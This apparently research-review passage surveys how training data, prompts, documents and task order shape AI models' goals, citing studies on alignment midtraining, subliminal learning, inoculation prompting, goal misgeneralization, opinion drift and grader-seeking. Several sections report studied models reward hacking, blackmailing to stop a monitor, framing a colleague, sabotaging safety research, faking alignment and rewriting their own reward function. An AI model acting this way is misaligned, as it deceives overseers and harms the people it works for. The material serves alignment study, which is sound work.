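Each scenario in the first set had around 2,800 good-conduct documents, so the fall from 45% to 9% is partly due to training on the test scenarios. The second column is better evidence that the model had learned something more general. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones.

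All the models then went through the same assistant training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained with added good examples chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained with added stories of bad conduct now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that earlier exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it.

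Timing mattered less than one might expect. Adding about 500 million tokens of good examples in a short extra stage at the end of pre-training gave a rate of 15.2% after assistant training, compared with 13.2% when ten times as much text was spread throughout pre-training. The added text lowered the average score across seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, but the version with documents throughout lost 11 points on two of the reasoning tests.

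Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as an agent, and each model was trained only once, without the reinforcement learning that reasoning models now get. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, addressed some of these limitations. The company trained copies of a model the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same good-conduct or bad-conduct documents, or on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training.

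On the original two-option scenarios, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. On tests with realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and models trained on either kind did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have made AI misconduct more prominent to the model, regardless of how the stories ended.

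Anthropic had better results with documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AIs. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on a large set of these cut one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that in a smaller model the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it encouraged the same behavior as the documents, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described one particular character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described many fictional AIs. The two results are compatible, and they leave open how much of the documents' effect lasts when later training rewards something unrelated.

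### Using documents to break a tie

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used documents to settle which of two goals a language model would learn from examples that fitted both. The model's task was to choose which of five ships to send on a trading run, and it could either follow a charter of seven rules or maximise profit. One copy of the model was first trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both copies were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship.

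In new cases where the two goals conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, although both had learned from the same examples. This is the clearest evidence in this section that earlier text can determine which of two equally good explanations of those examples a model applies in new situations.

The effect was fragile. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones where the dispatcher chose the goal opposed to the documents. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. The new examples were consistent only with the other goal, so a model that fits them has to give that goal some weight. Yet the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so an interview would not have revealed the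 change.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of reading about the charter, even with no conflicting cases. In another model, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. After reinforcement learning with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the profitable ship.

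The documents also only partly extended the goal to new rules. The researchers demonstrated five of the seven rules and covered the other two only in the documents. In the larger of two models, compliance with those two rules was 53%, compared with 19% for a model that had not read about the charter. In the smaller one, it was 37% compared with 26%. Compliance was lower when the documents described the two rules but included no examples of anyone following them. The experiment used an invented world and much lighter training than a commercial model receives, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

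### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike the data in the cases so far, training data can encourage a trait that a person could not predict from reading it. Cloud and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers also became fonder of owls, although nothing in them referred to animals. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting as the same model.

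A short calculation shows why a shared start matters. Write the student's parameters, the numbers that define its network, as $\theta_0$. The teacher started there too, and acquiring the trait moved it a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction $v$, to $\theta_0 + \epsilon v$. On any given inputs, the two models' outputs then differ by about $\epsilon J v$, where $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. A small training step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared difference between the outputs moves the student by

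$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\epsilon\, J^{\top} J v$$

and the part of this movement that lies along the teacher's direction is

$$v^{\top}\Delta\theta = \eta\,\epsilon\,\lVert J v\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative for any inputs. By learning to match the teacher on number sequences, the student moves towards the teacher overall, or at least doesn't move away. If the two had started from different parameters, matching outputs would not imply moving in direction $v$. The calculation covers one small step and doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will become visible.

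Filtering the data for signs of the trait may therefore fail. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student picked up a teacher's intentions even though the researchers had removed every case of the teacher acting on them. In other experiments, a student acquired the teacher's liking for a target even though a language model that knew the target had filtered the answers. Forethought worries that companies routinely train new models on the outputs of older ones, selecting outputs that solve a problem without regard to the attitudes they might carry. OpenAI's reuse of outputs full of references to goblins was a visible case because anyone could have searched for the word, but no search term would reveal a trait carried by number sequences.

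### When cheating in training spreads

Instructions attached to the tasks are the most direct test of whether something besides the reward can change what a model pursues. The test starts from reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a program that has to pass some checks might quit before they run, so that none can fail.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that allowed reward hacking. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in ways unrelated to coding tests, including sabotaging safety research, reasoning about harmful goals and pretending to be aligned. Broad misconduct that follows from narrow training is called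 emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues had first reported it in models fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the prompt's instructions to present reward hacking as acceptable in these tasks, but left the reward unchanged. The models still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to misconduct elsewhere. This method, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable of the remedies they tried.

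Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison with an open model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. In the prompt, they included hints about the available hacks. Five runs used this prompt alone. In others, they added that passing the tests was the only goal and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". By the end of their runs, models that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt.

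The researchers scored each trained model on ten measures of misconduct. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would have led the firm to expand the model's role. Models that learned to cheat under the plain prompt became clearly more misaligned as they did so. Those trained with the added permission scored very similarly to models that never learned to cheat.

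These results bear closely on whether the reward function fully specifies what an agent should pursue. In both conditions, the models were rewarded for passing the tests, and they earned that reward in the same way. Blackmail and framing a colleague never came up in training, so the reward function did not cover them. The conditions differed by a few words of instruction, which changed how the models behaved in such situations.

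The two groups seem to have done different things, since writing a program that gets around the tests is cheating under one prompt and following instructions under the other. This may well be why the remedy works. But the reward function measures only whether the tests pass, so it doesn't reflect this difference. Someone who reviewed the reward function and the score curves without reading the prompts would have had little reason to expect different results.

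Jose and Stastny's result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and they cite an earlier replication on other open models in which the permission had no measured benefit.

### Why naming a trait can weaken it

Inoculation prompting also works in supervised fine-tuning, where its effect is easier to isolate. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits and applies them to other subjects. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish" and the prompt was removed after training, the model answered in English, often still in capitals. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but stopped using capitals.

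They propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so that training has less to change. For a single choice made by the softmax function, supervised training raises the score $\eta_y$ of the demonstrated option $y$ at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \eta_y}\ln \pi_y = 1 - \pi_y$$

Suppose the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99. If the added sentence raises the probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05. The added sentence doesn't change the probability of capitals, so training still pushes hard towards them. A real network makes many linked choices, but the same thing happens at each one.

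Their other experiments mostly support this. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three different datasets, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each dataset, such as writing insecure code, because the prompt accounted only for the malice. A similarly worded prompt that did not mention insecure code had no such effect on misalignment. In a separate test, a prompt that relied on an invented fact worked only after the model had learned the fact.

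The explanation may be incomplete. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke that attributes part of the benefit to the mere presence of a fixed prompt. A model can associate everything it learned with that prompt, regardless of the prompt's content, and show less of it when the prompt is missing. Tan and colleagues' failed prompts suggest that the meaning matters too, and both effects could operate at once.

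### What stays behind the prompt

A trait that training ties to a prompt may reappear when a similar prompt is used. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time during training when the prompt included an added sentence about how the test would pass, and almost never once that sentence was removed. The researchers interpret this as prompt-dependent behaviour that has not become deeply rooted.

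Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but could turn broadly misaligned when a prompt resembled the one used in training. Even harmless prompts of a similar form set off the misaligned behavior, as did some with the opposite meaning.

Other common remedies had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but the rate reached 22.3% when the prompt asked it to format the answer as Python code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations could also still misbehave when given code-like prompts.

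Inoculation left less conditional misconduct when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning. This is mildly reassuring for commercial models, because their reinforcement learning usually has both features. However, these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and some of the misconduct remained in every version.

Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with an invented token, trained to represent the unwanted trait, and deleted the token before release so that users could not type it to trigger the trait. One ordinarily inoculated model, trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 32% of the time when the English description of the trait was typed in. When the invented token was used in training instead, the rate was 0.1%. The method failed on flattery and harassment. An attacker with access to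 the weights could also restore the trait in two of three models. In one, the trait was nearly as strong as after inoculation with an English prompt, and in the other it was about half as strong. Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behaviour but does not delete it.

Developers use inoculation despite these gaps. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a study by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

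### Permission given in advance

An instruction that permits cheating helps only if the developer controls the training in which the cheating occurs. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could give the same permission beforehand. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents (200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Training on these documents shifted the model's stated beliefs as intended on every test. The model described reward hacking favorably, defended that view in debate and rated its own cheating less harshly.

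The researchers then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The model learned to cheat sooner and became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 over the five runs with the plain prompt and no documents. Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning, mostly on the blackmail test, but the difference persisted when they left that test out. Adding the permission to the prompts still helped, although one version worked unreliably on this model.

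Documents could change the effect of the same training when they introduced a new connection. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat alone changed the model's ethical reasoning much, but a model trained on the documents before learning to cheat gave markedly more answers based on consequences.

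Jose and Stastny think the first attempt failed because pre-training had already taught the model to associate cheating with bad character, and 200 million tokens were too few to undo an association learned from hundreds of billions or more. The documents may have strengthened it by mentioning cheating so often. A larger or more specific set of documents might work better. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company uses in training, already includes a form of inoculation.

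## The order and mix of training tasks

Instructions and documents can change what a model learns from a given set of tasks. Designers also choose the tasks, how often each one appears and which comes first. A systematic study of these choices produced the maze agents that favoured crosses or red things depending on their earlier training.

### One goal after another

Brown and Young built their goals from three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 objects. They trained one agent on each object for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black objects, so some copies trained on the same object again. This produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in all.

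In the tests, each maze held two objects. The researchers added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, giving 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent ran 100 episodes with every pair, and the researchers counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training did not require these choices to be consistent, so an agent could have preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings. To check, Brown and Young gave each object an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players, in which the gap between two scores predicts how often one player beats the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's object pairs and tested them on the rest. For 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Each agent therefore had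 something close to a single ranking of objects, including objects it had never encountered in training.

The rankings showed three patterns. First, some features dominated others. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, mattered least. An agent trained only on red crosses mainly went for crosses, while one trained only on red diamonds mainly went for red things, even though their reward functions differed only in the target object.

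Preferences from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds, far more than an agent trained on red crosses alone did. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalised those preferences, because its mazes contained no blue things or diamonds.

The third pattern appears when the two goals share a feature. An agent that has learned to pursue red diamonds already tends to approach a red cross, so training it on red crosses mostly strengthens its preference for red. Reversing the order of training could therefore change the final ranking substantially. When the goals shared no feature, the order had no strong effect.

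### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its list of training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8-million-parameter network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change them.

The ten numbers determine a value for each colour and shape, and an object's value $v$ is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. If a maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability of reaching $a$ first is

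$$P(a) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{1 + e^{v_a} + e^{v_b}}$$

where the 1 stands for reaching neither. In a training maze with only the goal $g$, the probability of success is $p = e^{v_g}/(1+e^{v_g})$. Each simulated training stage adjusts the ten numbers to increase

$$J = p + \tau\left[-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The part in brackets is the entropy of the outcome. It keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect, since real agents sometimes fail too, and the weight $\tau$ sets how strongly. The slope of $J$ with respect to $p$ is

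$$1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v_g$$

so training raises the goal's value until it reaches $1/\tau$ and then stops. The fitted $\tau$ was 0.698, which gives a final value of 1.43 and a success rate of about 81%.

Many combinations of colour and shape values add up to 1.43. The method divides the increase using a fitted table of similarities between features. Let $K(o,g)$ be the sum of the similarities between each feature of object $o$ and each feature of the goal. When a stage has run to completion, the value of any object $o$ has changed by

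$$\Delta v_o = \left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_g\right)\frac{K(o,g)}{K(g,g)}$$

where $v_g$ is the goal's value before the stage began. The similarity of a feature to itself determines how fast the agent learns to value it: 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. This accounts for the dominant features. The bracket is the goal's shortfall, which is smaller if the agent already values one of the goal's features, so less value is left for the other feature to gain. Psychologists have long known a similar effect in animals, called blocking, and the method takes its inspiration from a 1972 model of animal conditioning.

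The table below shows the results of the formula with the fitted similarities and initial values of zero. The last two columns give the predicted choices in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Red ring | Blue cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0.47 | 0.97 | 29% | 50% |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.07 | 0.36 | 51% | 28% |
| Red crosses, then red diamonds | 1.03 | 0.82 | 43% | 39% |

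The first two agents finish training on the same task and have the same success rate on it under the formula, but they make opposite choices in the new maze. The last two agents train on the same two tasks in different orders. One clearly prefers the red ring, and the other is close to indifferent.

To fit the similarities, Brown and Young simulated the training of each agent, compared the predicted choices with the real ones and adjusted the table to reduce the error. They included another 190 agents whose training mazes sometimes contained a distractor, a second object that earned nothing. They fitted a single set of 57 numbers to all 298 agents. The resulting simulation correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear favourite, or 79.03% after they dropped the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

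Those figures cover the agents used for fitting. In the more demanding tests, the method must predict the results of training that was not used to fit it. The table gives its average error, measured as the KL divergence between real and predicted choices, and the errors of two simplified versions.

| Method | All agents | Held-out training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
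|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Guessing at random | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The method predicted the behaviour of two-stage agents fairly well, even though it was fitted only to one-stage agents. Its predictions were much worse when it used only the last stage, so an agent's earlier goals matter. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method. In these mazes, the set of goals an agent had trained on explained far more of its behaviour than their order did.

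The method could also be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had an error of 0.092. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and one random seed per training history. The dominance of shape over colour probably results from the kind of network they used.

### When rare levels decide the goal

Distractors can affect which goal an agent learns when the reward is consistent with more than one. Suppose the agent is learning to reach a red cross and each maze also contains a worthless red ring. At the start, the simulated agent is equally likely to reach the cross, the ring or neither. If we ignore the similarities between features, the first update raises the value of crosses twice as much as the value of red, and lowers the value of rings. Without the ring, the values of red and crosses would rise equally. The reward function is the same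 in both cases, but the ring makes "go to red things" a worse policy.

A designer may not know which misunderstanding to guard against, and the levels that would expose it may be rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how rare these levels can be before an agent learns the wrong goal. They call a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal, or proxy, can reduce the agent's reward there. They trained agents with between 0.001% and 10% distinguishing levels, and with 0% and 100% for comparison, then tested them on distinguishing levels.

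Ordinary training maximises the average return over levels drawn at random, so rare levels have little effect. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, an agent that plays perfectly everywhere else and earns nothing in those levels loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce that agent. The paper proves more generally that whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible score, some policy that fully pursues the proxy scores well enough for training to stop. The theorem doesn't establish that training will find this policy, so the researchers tested whether it does in three small grid worlds.

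| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents competently pursued the proxy. In CoinRun, 2% was enough to greatly reduce the problem, so no single percentage is safe for every task.

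### Choosing levels by regret

The alternative is to train more often on the levels where the agent does badly compared with what is possible. An agent's regret in level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there. When the cheese is elsewhere and the agent never reaches it, the regret is as large as the return it could have earned. Low return alone would be a poor guide, because some levels are impossible and even the best agent earns nothing in them. Their regret is zero.

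Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all levels. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. Any policy within $\epsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\epsilon$ in every level, however rare. It therefore can't do badly in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and the designer doesn't need to know what the proxy is.

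Real methods only approximate this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two methods that store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. The first, a form of prioritised level replay, can store only levels found by random sampling. The second, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

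Both methods also need an estimate of the best possible return in each level. One estimator used the highest return the agent had achieved there, and the other calculated the true maximum with a program written for the task.

In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and estimator led agents to the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while training on random levels needed about 10%. ACCEL with the exact maximum succeeded in all three worlds at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to one in 100,000. With none, it could succeed only if its edits could create them.

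ACCEL with the estimated maximum failed seriously in Keys and Chests, where it did worse than training on random levels. A distinguishing level there has ten keys but only three chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. The best return so far stays low, so the estimated regret does too, and the method fills its store with other levels. Better editing then worsens the problem because it produces more of those other levels.

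The approach also depends on a correct reward in the rare levels. Regret-based selection would train the agent most on the levels that designers check least, so the agent would thoroughly learn any error in the reward there. The approach is best suited to cases like CoinRun, in which the reward function already identifies the right goal but the usual levels do not test it.

### Passing through the wrong goal

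The mix of levels also affects which goals an agent pursues before it learns the intended one. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version of Cheese in the Corner, set in an open 11 by 11 grid. The cheese is in the top left corner in some levels and placed at random in the rest.

Agents trained only on levels with the cheese in the corner learned to go to the corner, while those trained only on random placements learned to find the cheese without first favouring the corner. When 60% of the training levels placed the cheese at random, a typical agent went through three phases. It first moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. It then headed for the corner, collecting the cheese if it lay on a shortest path, and only later learned to go to the cheese wherever it was. Each phase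 lasted a long time and ended rather suddenly. Stopping training during the second phase would have produced a corner-seeking agent, even though most of its training levels had placed the cheese at random.

The paper explains this as a trade-off between regret and complexity. For an idealised Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ episodes, a simpler policy remains preferable to a better but more complex one as long as, roughly,

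$$\frac{n}{\ln n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the difference in complexity and $\Delta G$ the difference in average regret. The researchers' estimates of complexity for the three phases averaged about 30, 126 and 328. Take a complexity difference of 200 and a regret difference of 0.1. The better policy then wins after about 20,000 episodes. If the levels that separate the two policies become ten times rarer, the regret difference falls to 0.01 and the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. On this account, a small share of distinguishing levels can be enough if training lasts long enough, but the share and the length of training have to be considered together.

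The formula describes the idealised learner, and its exact relation to ordinary training is still an open problem. The experiments do confirm the predicted pattern of sudden drops in regret accompanied by rises in complexity.

Removing a few training levels can affect which policy an agent learns, even when a reviewer would probably think the change trivial. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (2026), Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues removed about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions from the same 60% mix. In these positions, the cheese was right next to the corner and the agent started along the adjoining wall, on the other side of the corner. The share of runs that reached the cheese-seeking phase fell from 91.4% to 67.0%, whereas removing the mirror-image positions at the opposite corner left it at 89.0%. An agent that runs to the corner in one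 of the removed positions ends up one step from the cheese, which may be why these positions helped agents discover the better policy.

### Sequences and mixtures in language models

Language models bring far more prior behaviour to each stage than a maze agent does, and their stages often use different training methods as well as different tasks. In an early experiment, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a deliberate sequence of tasks that became progressively easier to exploit. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that the models sometimes went on to rewrite their own reward function, which they had never been trained to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of attempts in the test environments, but neither retraining on honest behaviour nor training for harmlessness eliminated it. According to the review,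 the sequence was artificial and similar conditions may not arise naturally.

This experiment and the later one by MacDiarmid and colleagues on cheating in coding tasks both show that training on exploitable tasks can affect behavior elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the effect of task order.

Order and mix are easier to separate in an experiment on political and social opinions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built 11 sets of training data in which the share of answers from one group ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They then trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters using up to three methods:

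- supervised fine-tuning on the given answers
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers
- group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question

When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance in their data on questions the training had covered, whichever methods the researchers used. Reasoning before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, but the models still leaned towards the more common opinions. This lean carried over to questions the training had not covered, but it was smaller there and stopped growing once one group supplied about 70% of the answers.

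The order of the last two methods mattered. Models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated least, while those trained in the reverse order exaggerated more. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model very confident in its answers, which leaves GRPO with little to compare. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, a group of eight samples will be identical in about 92% of cases. All eight then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. This explanation fits the results, but they present it only as a possibility.

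They also tested whether later training can remove an opinion that earlier training put there. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on data split roughly evenly between the groups, brought models to about equal agreement with both, whatever their starting position. DPO on balanced data left models close to where they had started.

The difference follows from what each method optimises. Imitating a balanced set of answers favours giving each answer half the time. DPO instead measures changes from a reference model, normally the one from the previous stage. If a share $q$ of the pairs prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$, its ideal result is

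$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the pairs are balanced, the last factor is 1 and the earlier preference doesn't change. With a typical weight of $\beta = 0.1$, a model that favours $a$ by 99 to 1 would become balanced only if about 61% of the pairs favoured $b$. The same formula helps to explain the exaggeration, since a 60–40 split would turn a balanced model into one that favours $a$ by about 58 to 1. Real training stops short of these ideal results, but Liu and colleagues also found that undoing a strong preference with DPO took a clear majority of opposing opinions. For some starting models, no mixture they tried restored the balance in sequences that included GRPO.

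Models with similar opinions at the end of training can also differ in how easily those opinions are overridden. Among models trained in two stages that finished with a Republican lean, an override at the time of use changed 10% of answers if the first stage had been neutral and 2% if it had also leaned Republican. The two groups may have differed in how strongly they leaned, so the difference in first-stage training may not account for the whole gap.

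*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the views that Llama and Qwen models expressed on topics such as immigration and abortion during ordinary post-training. Supervised fine-tuning set these views early. One small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration within the first 9% of training on real chat conversations, but became more supportive of it when trained on a synthetic set of instructions instead. Later preference training usually changed the models' views much less.

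This resembles the persistence in the mazes, but the later data is part of the cause. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same views, so training on them does little to change the model's views. When the researchers built pairs with clearly different views, preference training could change the model's views, and the result depended on the algorithm.

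*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found a similar history for sycophancy. It traced when models acquired their final pattern of which questions they give in on after a user states an opinion. In most of the training recipes it followed closely, this pattern formed during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and later reinforcement learning changed it little. OLMo-2 32B was an exception, acquiring most of the pattern during reinforcement learning, and three other models acquired most of it in their last training stages. Because the study observed existing models, it can't establish what effect a different order of training would have had.

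Order affects abilities too. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), models with equal accuracy after two different kinds of training responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning, so a benchmark score taken between stages would not have predicted the difference. Training order can also leave a detectable trace in the model. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a model in two stages, then trained it to report which stage a name had come from. The model was right 79.8% of the time on names not covered by this extra training, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper doesn't claim that models use this information in normal operation.

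The language-model experiments therefore support two of the conclusions from the mazes, that earlier training can persist and that order can matter. Both effects depend heavily on the training method. The training data in the opinion experiments also directly favoured particular answers, whereas the maze rewards left the choice between colour and shape open. None of these language-model studies tested whether a familiar feature stops a model from learning a new one, or whether selecting tasks by regret prevents it from learning the wrong goal. So far, the evidence on those two questions comes from small worlds, where researchers can list every object and calculate the best possible score.

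## Task variety and learning to please the grader

Varied training helped the CoinRun and maze agents because they lost reward on some levels when they pursued the wrong goal. During training, a program or model called the grader assigns rewards, and a model can learn to work out what the grader will score highly and then do that. If it predicts correctly, it earns full reward whatever the task is, so adding more tasks would not expose this habit. Some researchers now expect varied training to make the habit more common in language models.

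Their argument depends on how many tasks a habit is useful in. A trick for parsing dates earns reward only in tasks that involve dates, so only those tasks strengthen it. Asking what the hidden tests will probably check can earn reward in almost any coding task, so all of those tasks strengthen it. When a developer adds new kinds of task, the general habit gets more practice but the date trick doesn't.

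### How much variety it would take

*Physics of RL* (2026) builds a toy model of this competition. In each task, the language model reasons about its grader in a share $p$ of its attempts and earns an average reward of $x$ in them. In its other attempts it relies on skills specific to the task and earns $y$. Its overall average is

$$\bar R = p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

The more often the model uses a skill, the faster training improves it, and training also shifts attempts towards whichever approach currently earns more reward. Grader reasoning and the local skill could each eventually earn full reward. On a single task, the model can come to rely on grader reasoning either because it earns more at the start and the local skill improves too slowly to catch up, or because the two start level and grader reasoning improves faster.

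A simplified calculation shows what happens with many tasks. When $p$ is small, gradient training raises it at a rate of about $p^2(x-y)$, which is the same as saying that $1/p$ falls at a rate of $x-y$. If $N$ tasks all strengthen the same habit, and practice on one counts fully towards the others, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{p}\right) \approx -N\,(x-y)$$

Suppose the model starts out reasoning about its grader in 1% of attempts, so $1/p$ is 100. On each task, this reasoning earns 0.4 more reward than the local skill for 5 units of time, until the local skill catches up. Each task therefore lowers $1/p$ by $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. After 25 tasks, $1/p$ has fallen to 50, so the model still reasons about its grader in only 2% of attempts when the advantage runs out. With about 50 tasks, this reasoning takes over.

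| Starting share of grader reasoning | Tasks needed for it to take over |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 50 |
| 0.1% | about 500 |
| 0.01% | about 5,000 |

If the habit starts out ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many tasks, so the boundary is a straight line on log-log axes. The full model in *Physics of RL* also gives a nearly straight boundary, even in simulations where the tasks differed and practice carried over more between similar ones.

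The result depends heavily on transfer. If practice on one task counted only a tenth as much towards the others, it would take about 490 tasks to have the effect of 50. If local skills transferred as well as the habit does, they would catch up $N$ times sooner, and variety would make no difference in this simplified version. The condition in the simulations was slightly weaker, in that reward-seeking rose with variety as long as it earned more reward on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

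The post acknowledges that several of its other assumptions are unrealistic. It assumes that each attempt either involves reasoning about the grader or doesn't, and that getting better at ordinary work never helps in the attempts that do. Dropping the second assumption would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The post also assumes that all tasks run in parallel, although it reports that a curriculum of increasingly hard tasks seemed to give similar results.

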